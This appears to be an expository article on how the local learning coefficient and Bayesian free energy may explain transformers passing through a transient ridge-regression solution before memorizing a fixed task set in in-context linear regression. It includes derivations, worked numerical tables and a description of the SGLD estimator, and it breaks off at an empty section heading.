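# Tracking the local learning coefficient through the rise and fall of transient solutions

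## The regression task and the solution that appears and then fades

A neural network may solve its task by one method early in training and by another later in the same run, even though the data and the objective stay the same. The earlier method is then a transient solution. Small networks that learn to solve linear regression problems are a clear example. The experimenter builds all the problems from a fixed set of tasks. For some sizes of that set, the network first learns a general method that works on any task, then replaces it with one that depends on the tasks in the set. One explanation is that the general method comes first because it is simpler and fades because it fits the training data less well. Researchers can test this explanation by tracking the local learning coefficient, a number that measures this kind of simplicity, at successive points in a training run.

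A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some data. Here it is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on them, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to study the run afterwards.

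A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in a sequence and at each position predicts what comes next from what came before. It learns in context when it solves a new problem from examples in its input, while its parameters stay fixed. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually output the French for the fourth. In-context learning happens within a single pass through the network, unlike training, which changes the parameters over many thousands of steps.

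### The task

The version of the problem that this line of work uses comes from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Behind every sequence there is a hidden vector $t$ of $D$ numbers, which is the task. The experimenter draws an input $x$, also $D$ numbers, from a standard normal distribution and computes

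$$y = t^\top x + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Repeating this $K$ times with the same $t$ gives the sequence $x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K$. The network never receives $t$. At position $k$ its context consists of the $k-1$ finished pairs and the new input $x_k$, and it has to predict $y_k$. The loss averages the squared error over all $K$ positions, so one sequence poses $K$ regression problems: the first comes with no examples, the last with $K-1$.

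Earlier experiments drew a new $t$ for every sequence. Raventós and colleagues instead drew $M$ vectors from a standard normal distribution before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence uses one of these vectors, chosen uniformly at random. The number $M$ is the task diversity. Inputs and noise are new for every sequence, so the same sequence practically never appears twice, but the $M$ vectors recur. "Memorizing" here means memorizing this set of vectors.

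Training loss is the error on sequences from the $M$ fixed tasks. New-task loss, which papers call out-of-distribution loss, is the error on sequences from new tasks drawn from the normal distribution.

The main study of the local learning coefficient in this setting is *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). It uses $D = 8$, $K = 16$ and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$, and trains a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. Each run lasts 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step, and yields 2,203 checkpoints. Every run starts from the same parameters, and the task sets are nested, so the 32 tasks of one run include the 16 of another. Raventós and colleagues used twice the noise variance, 0.25, and deeper, narrower networks, so the two studies' numbers do not always match.

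### Two ideal predictors

Linear regression is a convenient task because the best possible predictions are known exactly. Under squared error, the best guess for $y_k$ is its average value given everything in the context. The noise averages to zero, so this guess equals $\hat t_k^\top x_k$, where $\hat t_k$ is the posterior mean of $t$, meaning its average given the context. Bayes' rule weights each candidate $t$ in that average in proportion to its prior probability (how likely it was before any examples) times the probability of the observed $y$ values if that $t$ were the true one. The two ideal predictors differ only in the prior.

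Suppose first that $t$ must be one of the $M$ training tasks $t_1, \ldots, t_M$, all equally likely. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat t_k^{\,\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}, \qquad w_m = e^{-R_m/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $R_m = \sum_{j<k} (t_m^\top x_j - y_j)^2$ is the total squared error that task $t_m$ makes on the finished pairs. The name dMMSE stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. The predictor checks how well each stored task accounts for the pairs so far and takes a weighted average of the tasks. A task that misses the data by much gets a weight near zero. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

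Now suppose that $t$ can be any vector, with a standard normal prior. The weight of a candidate $t$ becomes the exponential of

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert Y - Xt\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert t\rVert^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far and $Y$ lists their targets. This is quadratic in $t$, so the posterior is itself Gaussian, and completing the square gives its mean:

$$\hat t_k^{\,\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

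Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and with no examples the estimate is the zero vector. This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate toward zero. It is optimal when every sequence has a freshly drawn task. The formula does not depend on the $M$ training tasks, so a network that predicts this way must compute a new estimate from each context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a network as computing "a data-dependent estimator inside its activations", where activations are the intermediate values of a single pass.

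A ridge solution is a set of parameters that makes the transformer predict approximately as ridge regression would, on both old and new tasks. A memorizing solution is a set of parameters that makes it predict approximately as dMMSE would. Both terms describe the transformer's behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues caution that a network may match an ideal predictor on the sequences tested without matching it on every possible input.

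For a fixed context, the dMMSE estimate converges to the ridge estimate as $M$ grows, because a larger sample of vectors from a normal distribution approximates that distribution more closely. Ridge regression is therefore nearly optimal on the training tasks when $M$ is large. At any finite $M$, a network can still lower its training loss by specializing in the $M$ tasks, but this raises its loss on other tasks.

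On training tasks, the two predictors differ most early in the context, where there is little data and the estimates depend mostly on the prior. With no examples, ridge regression estimates zero and dMMSE estimates the mean of the $M$ tasks. With three examples and eight unknown numbers, infinitely many vectors fit the data about equally well. Ridge regression gives a compromise among them that is pulled toward zero, while dMMSE only has to distinguish between $M$ known candidates, often possible with a few examples. By the sixteenth position, both estimates are close to the true task. In their trained networks, Carroll and colleagues found the largest variation across values of $M$ in the first five positions. It therefore matters that the loss includes every position, because training on the last prediction alone would do little to favor one method over the other.

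### A case in one dimension

A simple example has $D = 1$ and two training tasks, $t = +1$ and $t = -1$. The noise variance is 0.125, as in the main study, and the context holds a single pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$.

For dMMSE, the task $+1$ misses the observed value by 0.5 and gets the weight $\exp(-0.25/0.25) = e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. The task $-1$ misses by 1.5 and gets $\exp(-2.25/0.25) = e^{-9} \approx 0.0001$. The weighted average is

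$$\hat t^{\,\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{e^{-1} - e^{-9}}{e^{-1} + e^{-9}} \approx 0.999.$$

Ridge regression gives

$$\hat t^{\,\text{ridge}} = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{0.5}{1.125} \approx 0.444.$$

If the sequence comes from the training task $+1$, the observed 0.5 was a noisy reading of 1, and dMMSE corrects for almost all of the noise, while ridge regression is off by more than half. If the sequence comes from a new task, $t = 0.5$, dMMSE in effect rounds the answer to the nearest training task. In this case, for a next input of $x = 1$, the squared error against the noise-free target is about 0.249 for dMMSE and 0.003 for ridge regression.

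That single pair flatters ridge regression, since under the new task its noise happens to be exactly zero. Averaging over the noise, still with one pair at $x = 1$, gives a fairer comparison:

| Average squared error of the estimate | dMMSE | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, $t = +1$ or $-1$ | 0.007 | 0.111 |
| New task, $t = 0.5$ | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Ridge regression does about equally well on both rows. The memorizing predictor, dMMSE, does far better than ridge on the first row but about three times worse on the second, where more data does not help it. With four copies of the pair $(1, 0.5)$, the ridge estimate moves to 0.485, close to the true value, while dMMSE assigns more probability to $+1$.

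### How the transient came to light

Raventós and colleagues established the two end states by training transformers at many values of $M$ and comparing their predictions with those of both ideal predictors. Networks that had seen few tasks ended up close to dMMSE, while those that had seen very many ended up close to ridge regression, even though a solution with lower training loss existed. They also followed some smaller networks through training and plotted the squared difference between their predictions and those of ridge regression. Below a certain task diversity, the difference shrank, reached a minimum and then grew again as the network approached dMMSE. Their paper therefore already shows the transient, though mainly as evidence about the boundary between the two end states.

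In the same month, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, treated the effect as a finding in its own right and called it "forgetting". They used the same regression task and tracked the loss on training tasks and on new tasks. For intermediate task diversities, the new-task loss fell until it matched that of ridge regression, at which point it also equalled the training-task loss. It then rose, ending training between the losses of ridge regression and dMMSE. They suggested in passing that a bias toward simplicity might explain this. Carroll and colleagues later replicated the pattern and named it transient ridge.

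At the start of such a run, the predictions are useless and both losses are high. As the network begins to use the examples in its context, both losses fall together, and the new-task loss comes close to that of ridge regression. The training loss then keeps falling while the new-task loss starts to rise. The training step at which this reversal occurs depends on $M$, and it does not occur when $M$ is very small or very large.

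This only partly resembles ordinary overfitting, in which a network gets worse on fresh data from the same source as its training data. Here the network keeps improving on fresh sequences from the old tasks, so someone who monitored only that loss would not notice that the network had lost an ability.

The same rise and fall occurred in classification. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels. Each character class kept the same label throughout training, and the context always included examples of the class the network had to label. The network could answer by finding the matching image in the context and copying its label, or by recalling the label from its parameters. To separate the two, the researchers tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned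 labels, where only the context helps. Accuracy on that test rose and later decayed, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the decay because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs were set to last 50 million steps.

In the classification task, copying from the context is enough to get every training example right, so it is not obvious why recall should eventually replace it. Singh and colleagues could only conjecture that imperfect matching leaves copying with a slightly higher loss. In the regression task, the general solution's disadvantage follows from the formulas, and one can calculate its size for any $M$. This makes regression the better task for testing an explanation based on differences in fit.

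The finding that the general solution appears and then fades looks robust. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced it in regression, classification and a task of guessing the mix of balls in an urn. There is less agreement on how to interpret it. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general solution is approximately an unfinished version of the memorizing one, which the learner passes through on its way to memorizing. Most other accounts treat the two as separate, competing solutions.

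Any account has to explain why the network first learns ridge regression, which fits the training data worse than memorization, and why further training on the same tasks then replaces it. If training simply favoured the best fit, we would expect the final move to memorization but not the ridge regression that precedes it, while a preference for simplicity would explain why ridge regression forms first but leave its later loss unexplained.

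## What free energy predicts about the order of solutions

A trade-off between fit and simplicity could make ridge regression rise and then fall if the weight on fit grew during training. Bayesian statistics has such a trade-off. As the number of samples grows, the posterior distribution over a model's parameters can shift from a simple region with higher loss to a complex region with lower loss. A formula for the free energy gives the sample size at which this shift happens. Carroll and colleagues borrow this formula to predict when a transformer should pass through ridge regression. The formula uses the local learning coefficient (LLC) to measure simplicity.

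### Volume near a solution

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the expected loss $\ell$, with a small ball drawn around it. Some of the parameters in this ball have a loss within $\epsilon$ of $\ell(w^*)$, and $V(\epsilon)$ is their volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ in

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0,$$

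where $c$ is a constant, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $m$ is a positive integer known as the multiplicity, equal to 1 in the simplest cases. With $m = 1$, halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify parameters that are good enough. A solution with a low LLC needs less exact specification, and this is the sense in which it is simple.

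The exact value of $\lambda$ is easy to find when the loss has a simple form. For a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\ell(w) = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The volume of that ball is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$ and each direction contributes 1/2. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes 0, because the width of the low-loss region in that direction doesn't depend on $\epsilon$. A quartic direction contributes 1/4, since $w^4 < \epsilon$ means $|w| < \epsilon^{1/4}$. The loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ therefore has $\lambda = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1$, compared with 3/2 for a quadratic bowl in three dimensions.

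Contributions add up in this way when the loss is a sum of functions of separate coordinates. Watanabe (2022) notes in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that for a product of such functions, the LLC is the smallest of the factors' values. Products are common in neural networks because signals pass through one weight after another. For example, if a network with two weights outputs $abx$ and the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to $a^2b^2$ and the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. The area of this region within a square around the origin is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon)$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The two parameters together count as one quadratic direction, which is why twice the LLC is a kind of effective parameter count.

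The LLC does not measure curvature. If we multiply the loss by a factor $s$, the parameters within $\epsilon$ of the minimum are those that were within $\epsilon/s$ before. With $m = 1$, the volume becomes

$$V(\epsilon/s) \approx c\,s^{-\lambda}\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

so the constant changes and the exponent does not. Steepness in individual directions also affects only the constant. A three-dimensional bowl that is 100 times as steep has 1,000 times less low-loss volume at every $\epsilon$, and still has $\lambda = 3/2$. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

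Nobody can compute the LLC of a transformer exactly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for polynomials in two parameters, and other exact results cover particular families such as linear networks. For larger models, researchers have to estimate the LLC by sampling.

### Watanabe's formula

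In the Bayesian setting there is a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over parameters, and $\ell_n(w)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of $n$ samples. The posterior density is proportional to $e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. The free energy of a region $\mathcal{U}$ is minus the logarithm of its total weight:

$$F_n(\mathcal{U}) = -\log \int_{\mathcal{U}} e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

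A simplified case shows where the LLC enters. Suppose that the prior is flat, that $m = 1$, and that the average loss on the samples equals the expected loss. The loss at the minimum $u$ then contributes a factor $e^{-n\ell(u)}$ to the whole region. Each parameter also carries a weight that falls exponentially with $n$ times its excess loss over $u$, so parameters with an excess well above $1/n$ hardly count. The volume that remains is about $V(1/n) \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}$, and minus its logarithm is $\lambda \log n - \log c$. Doing the integral exactly adds one more constant:

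$$F_n(\mathcal{U}) \approx n\,\ell(u) + \lambda \log n - \log c - \log\Gamma(\lambda+1),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. Complexity costs $\lambda\log n$ because the volume of good parameters shrinks as more data makes the posterior more demanding. The constant $c$, which carries the curvature, does not grow with $n$.

The general theorem allows for the randomness of the samples. In Watanabe's form it is

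$$F_n(\mathcal{U}) = n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n - (m(u)-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ stands for random terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. When every direction is quadratic, $\lambda = d/2$ and the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models.

The theorem requires independent samples from one distribution, a prior that is positive at $u$, and a likelihood that depends smoothly enough on the parameters. The point $u$ must also be a local minimum of the expected negative log-likelihood, and $\mathcal{U}$ must be a closed ball that contains no better point and no equally good point with a lower LLC.

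A further condition, relatively finite variance, limits how much the log-likelihood ratio between $u$ and any other point can fluctuate compared with its mean. It holds whenever some parameter in the region reproduces the true distribution. Watanabe warns that the free energy can behave differently when no parameter does and many parameters give the same predictions, as in a neural network. The guarantee does not cover the ridge solution, because its predictions differ from the true averages for finite $M$.

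### The crossover between two solutions

Let $u$ be the ridge solution and $v$ the memorizing solution, with neighbourhoods $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{V}$. Write $\Delta\ell = \ell(u) - \ell(v)$ for the amount by which ridge fits worse, and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda(v) - \lambda(u)$ for the amount by which memorizing is more complex. The log-odds of the two regions are the difference of their free energies. If the lower-order terms cancel, this leaves

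$$\log\frac{p_n(\mathcal{U})}{p_n(\mathcal{V})} \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n - \Delta\ell\; n.$$

A positive value means that the posterior puts more probability near ridge. When both gaps are positive, the logarithmic term can dominate at first, but the linear term always overtakes it. The two are equal when

$$\frac{\log n}{n} = \frac{\Delta\ell}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

For $n$ above about 2.7, the left side falls steadily, so the crossover comes later when the loss gap is smaller or the LLC gap is larger. The equation has a second solution close to $n = 1$, which can be ignored because the formula only holds for large $n$. The left side never exceeds about 0.37, so if the ratio on the right is larger than that, the memorizing solution has the higher posterior probability from the start.

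As an illustration, take a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 20.

| Samples $n$ | Complexity term, $20\log n$ | Loss term, $0.01\,n$ | Log-odds for ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 138.2 | 10 | 128.2 |
| 2,000 | 152.0 | 20 | 132.0 |
| 10,000 | 184.2 | 100 | 84.2 |
| 19,000 | 197.0 | 190 | 7.0 |
| 21,000 | 199.0 | 210 | −11.0 |
| 40,000 | 211.9 | 400 | −188.1 |

The crossover is near $n = 19{,}800$. Ridge's advantage is largest at $n = \Delta\lambda/\Delta\ell = 2{,}000$ and shrinks after that. The preference switches abruptly relative to the length of the whole process. At 19,000 samples the odds are about 1,100 to 1 for ridge, and at 21,000 they are about 57,000 to 1 against it. Halving the loss gap to 0.005 slightly more than doubles the crossover, to about 42,600, because $\log n$ is also larger there.

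These figures ignore the lower-order terms. Adding a constant of 50 to the log-odds in favour of ridge moves the crossover from 19,800 to about 25,300, and a constant of −50 moves it to about 14,100. A constant below −132 removes the ridge phase, because the log-odds for ridge never exceed 132 without it. Constants of this size are plausible in a large network. If the memorizing basin were twice as steep as the ridge basin in 200 quadratic directions, its volume would be smaller by a factor of $2^{100}$, which alone would add 69 to the log-odds for ridge. The multiplicity matters much less. At $n = 20{,}000$, changing $m$ by one changes the log-odds by 2.3.

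In a small enough model, one can check the predicted crossover against the posterior. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and whose solutions look like regular polygons. For the move from a four-sided to a five-sided solution, the formula predicts a crossover at 327 samples without a constant and at 380 with one. They estimated the constant from the prior alone. For the move from five to six sides, the predicted crossover was 601 samples, and the posterior they sampled shifted between 600 and 700.

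### Squared error as a log-likelihood

The formula assumes that $\ell$ is a negative log-likelihood, whereas the transformers minimize the mean squared error. The two are related through an assumption about noise. If the model treats each $y_k$ as its prediction $\hat y_k$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, then

$$-\log p(y_k \mid \text{context}) = \frac{(y_k - \hat y_k)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

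With $s^2 = 0.125$, the true noise variance in the main study, the squared error has to be multiplied by 4. This factor also depends on what counts as one sample. If a sample is a whole sequence, the factor becomes 64, because the log-likelihoods of its 16 predictions add up, whereas the training loss averages them. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a loss over overlapping contexts is not a log-likelihood over independent observations. They also describe a version with independent observations, where each sequence contributes one prediction at a randomly chosen position, so the factor is 4.

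Rescaling increases the loss gap but leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. If the example's gap of 0.01 is in mean squared error, the crossover is near 4,170 samples with the factor of 4 and near 158 with the factor of 64. The order of the two solutions stays the same, but the crossover in the original example takes more than 100 times as many samples as the one with the factor of 64.

Ordinary training has no obviously correct choice of $s^2$. Langevin training adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, and the amount of noise determines $s^2$. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* derives that Langevin training at temperature $T$ samples a Bayesian posterior with noise variance $T/2$.

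The derivation in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) does not apply to training without added noise, so the scale is still unknown for the transformers here.

The polygon result is sensitive to the same kind of factor. Chen and colleagues write their likelihood with a factor of one half on the squared error, but compute the crossover from a loss without it. Including the factor would move the predicted crossover from 601 to about 1,320, well outside the range in which they saw the posterior shift. The reported agreement therefore holds only if their sampler also omitted the factor.

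### Low, intermediate and high task diversity

Task diversity affects both gaps. The loss gap shrinks as $M$ grows, and the first position gives a lower bound on it. At that position, the memorizing predictor estimates the task as the mean $\bar t$ of the $M$ tasks, while the other predictor estimates it as zero. Their expected squared errors therefore differ by $\lVert\bar t\rVert^2$, which averages $8/M$ over random draws of the task set. Since the memorizing predictor is also optimal at every other position, the gap in the loss averaged over 16 positions is typically at least $0.5/M$. The example's gap of 0.01 is this minimum for $M = 50$.

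The LLC of the memorizing solution should grow with $M$, because the parameters have to encode more task vectors. The ridge solution does not store the tasks, so there is no similar reason for its LLC to grow. Carroll and colleagues derive three cases from these two trends.

| Task diversity | Loss of the memorizing solution, relative to ridge | LLC of the memorizing solution, relative to ridge | Expected course of training |
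|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Much lower | Straight to memorizing |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | Toward ridge first, then to memorizing, with a later switch for larger $M$ |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | To ridge, with no departure before training ends |

At low $M$ there is no trade-off, since the memorizing solution is both simpler and more accurate. A network needs less machinery to store two vectors than to perform regression on arbitrary data. At high $M$ the trade-off still exists, but the run ends before the crossover. Carroll and colleagues expect gradual changes between the three cases.

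A toy calculation illustrates how quickly the crossover moves as $M$ grows. It assumes that each stored task takes up eight quadratic directions, one for each of its numbers, which gives the memorizing solution an LLC of $4M$. The ridge solution is given an arbitrary LLC of 100, and the loss gap is set to its minimum, multiplied by 64 to convert it to a log-likelihood per sequence. For $M = 16$, the memorizing solution has the lower LLC, 64, so the ridge solution never has the lower free energy. The crossover comes at about 138 sequences for $M = 32$, 15,900 for $M = 128$, and 1.8 million for $M = 1{,}024$. A real transformer may not store tasks this way, but the crossover will come much later as $M$ rises whenever the LLC gap grows and the loss gap shrinks.

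This account can therefore be tested by measuring the LLC. The LLC of the memorizing solution should start below that of ridge and rise above it as $M$ grows, crossing it near the values of $M$ at which transience begins. Within a run that switches, the later solution should have the higher LLC. A preference for simplicity alone would not imply that transience begins near the point where the two measured LLCs cross.

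### From a posterior to a training run

Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian posteriors, but a training run follows a single path through parameter space. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the formula only for qualitative predictions. Applying the formula to training requires three assumptions, each of which can fail independently of the others.

The first premise is that training steps stand in for the number of samples, but $n$ cannot be the actual number of sequences processed. In the main study, the turning point for $M = 64$, the step with the lowest new-task loss, came at step 9,200, after about 9.4 million sequences. The toy calculation puts the crossover for this $M$ at about 2,400 sequences, less than three training steps. With the same loss gap, a crossover at 9.4 million sequences would require an LLC gap of about 290,000, more than a fifth of the largest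 LLC that a network with 2.65 million parameters can have. The premise is more believable in a weaker form, in which the weight on loss relative to complexity increases with training at some unknown rate. This is enough to predict the order of the solutions, but not the step at which the turning point occurs.

Theoretical work on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on random batches, only partly supports this weaker premise. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material. Under its assumptions, SGD settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that gives more weight to regions SGD can easily reach. This supports giving the LLC a role in gradient training. But the result describes a steady state in a region where the LLC is roughly constant, and a move from the ridge solution to the memorizing one leaves such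 a region.

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes a rival view, in which the trade-off depends on the learning rate (the size of the training steps) rather than the amount of data. In this view, SGD minimizes the average training loss minus a temperature times an entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread. The temperature rises with the learning rate, so at a fixed learning rate the balance between loss and entropy would stay fixed however long training lasts. In the main study, the learning rate rose throughout the first 50,000 steps, and the turning points for all $M$ up to 256 fell within that period. A rising temperature gives entropy more weight, which should favour the simpler solution just when the networks were leaving it. This conflict is not decisive, because the proposal concerns where SGD settles and the study used a different optimizer, Adam. But it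 does show that minimizing a free energy does not by itself imply a shift toward complexity, since that shift comes from letting $n$ grow.

The second premise is that the lower-order terms cancel. The theorem does not guarantee this, and the two solutions may well differ in curvature and in their distance from the centre of the prior. The first two terms also cannot produce grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and later moves to a simpler, general solution with equal loss. Because the losses are equal, the formula gives the simpler solution the advantage at every $n$, so the memorizing stage should not occur. Carroll and colleagues note that lower-order terms could account for it. If so, the same terms could matter in the regression task, and an explanation that includes them only when the leading terms fail would be hard to refute.

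The third premise is that ridge and memorizing are separate basins, each with its own minimum. The LLC and the theorem both require a local minimum, and it is not certain that the ridge solution is one when $M$ is finite. If a path of steadily falling loss leads from ridge to memorizing, then training slows down near ridge, and comparing the free energies of two basins is the wrong description. Turnbull and Simon's view of the general solution as an unfinished version of the memorizing one would fit that case better.

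Even with two true basins, a posterior can shift between them when a training run cannot. The posterior at each $n$ covers the whole parameter space, but gradient descent follows a path through it, which a barrier of high loss can block. Chen and colleagues found that the move from five to six sides appeared in the posterior but in none of their training runs. They conjecture that each transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not the converse.

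The three premises together also imply that training should end in memorization for every finite $M$, if it lasts long enough and the network can represent the solution, because a linear term eventually exceeds a logarithmic one. Above the task diversity threshold, however, the trained networks stay near ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion: the network may be too small to memorize so many tasks accurately, training may have been too short, the network may lose its capacity to change, or gradient training may differ from Bayesian inference here. Too little training is not an obvious explanation, because the turning points just below the threshold came before step 30,000 in runs of 150,000 steps.

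## Estimating the coefficient at one checkpoint

To estimate the LLC of a large network, Lau and colleagues replaced the volume in its definition with an average that a computer can approximate. Their method starts from a checkpoint, makes many random changes to its parameters, favouring those that keep the loss low, and measures how much the loss rises on average. A larger rise gives a higher LLC estimate.

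### The estimator

Let $w^*$ be the checkpoint and $\ell_n(w)$ the average loss on $n$ samples. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over parameters $w$ drawn from the localized posterior,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The inverse temperature $n\beta$ is the weight on the loss. The factor $\beta$ rescales the number of samples $n$, so only the product matters. The localization strength $\gamma$ sets the penalty on distance from the checkpoint, and this penalty replaces the ball in the LLC's definition.

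A short calculation shows why the average recovers the LLC. Near a minimum with multiplicity 1, the volume of parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $h$ is proportional to $h^\lambda$, so the volume at excess loss $h$ is proportional to $h^{\lambda-1}$. The posterior multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta h}$. If the localization term is weak enough to ignore, the average excess loss is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty h\cdot h^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta h}\,dh}{\int_0^\infty h^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta h}\,dh} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

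and multiplying by $n\beta$ leaves $\lambda$. The argument requires $n\beta$ to be large enough that the sampled parameters stay in the region where the power law holds.

Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy. Watanabe showed that for $\beta = 1/\log n$ the posterior average of $n\ell_n(w)$ matches the two leading terms of the free energy. Subtracting $n\ell_n(w^*)$ leaves about $\lambda\log n$, and dividing by $\log n$ gives the estimator. This is why $\beta = 1/\log n$ is the default.

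### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

To draw from the localized posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise. The sampler starts at $w_0 = w^*$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_{B_t}(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size (papers write it $\epsilon$, which above stands for the loss tolerance), $\nabla\ell_{B_t}$ is the gradient of the average loss on a random batch $B_t$, and $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term lowers the loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls the parameters back toward the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. Hoogland et al. and Carroll et al. print the update with a plus sign before the bracket and with $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$. The plus sign would make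 the update climb the loss, so it is presumably a misprint.

A chain is one sequence of updates. Its early steps lie too close to the checkpoint to represent the posterior, so researchers discard them as burn-in and average the loss over the rest. The average reuses the batch losses that the sampler already computes at each step, so a step takes about as much compute as a step of training.

### What the estimator returns for a quadratic bowl

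Suppose that the loss near $w^*$ is a quadratic bowl with curvature $\mu_i$ in direction $i$. If $u_i$ is the displacement in that direction, the excess loss is $\frac12\sum_i \mu_i u_i^2$ and the exponent of the posterior is

$$-\frac12\sum_i (n\beta\mu_i + \gamma)\,u_i^2.$$

Each $u_i$ is then normally distributed with mean zero and variance $1/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$. The average excess loss is $\frac12\sum_i \mu_i/(n\beta\mu_i+\gamma)$, so the estimator returns

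$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the same formula and point out that it is half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

As an example, take three directions with curvatures 1, 0.001 and 0.00001. All three are quadratic, so the true LLC is 1.5.

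| $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | From $\mu=1$ | From $\mu=0.001$ | From $\mu=0.00001$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.889 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.484 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
| 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 1.373 |

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above $\gamma/n\beta$, 1/4 if its curvature equals $\gamma/n\beta$, and nearly nothing if its curvature is far below. The estimate is thus a soft count of the directions that the loss constrains more strongly than the localization term does. The cut-off, $\gamma/n\beta$, depends on the settings. It is 0.00033 in the first row, and raising $\gamma$ to 1 increases it to 0.033, which removes the middle direction from the count.

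Unlike the exact LLC, the estimate depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 4 has the same effect as multiplying $n\beta$ by 4. Estimates made with different loss scales are therefore not comparable, even at the same nominal settings.

A contribution of 1/4 is also ambiguous, because it can come from a quartic direction or from a quadratic one at the cut-off. Raising $n\beta$ can distinguish the two cases, because the quadratic direction's contribution then grows toward 1/2 while the quartic direction's stays near 1/4.

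In a large network, even very flat directions can together add a lot to the estimate. A direction whose curvature is a thousandth of the cut-off adds only 0.0005, but two million such directions add 1,000.

### Choosing the settings

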